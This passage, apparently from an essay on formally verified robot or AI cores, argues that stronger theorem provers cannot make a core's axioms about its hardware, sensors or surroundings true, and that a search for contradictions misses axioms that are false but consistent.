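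Better provers also do not make the axioms true. The 722 manuscripts are not evidence for a core's assumptions about its hardware, its sensors or the people around it. A designer could use a strong prover to look for contradictions in those axioms before switching the core on, but this search would not find an axiom that is false but consistent with the others, such as the one about the robot's motor.
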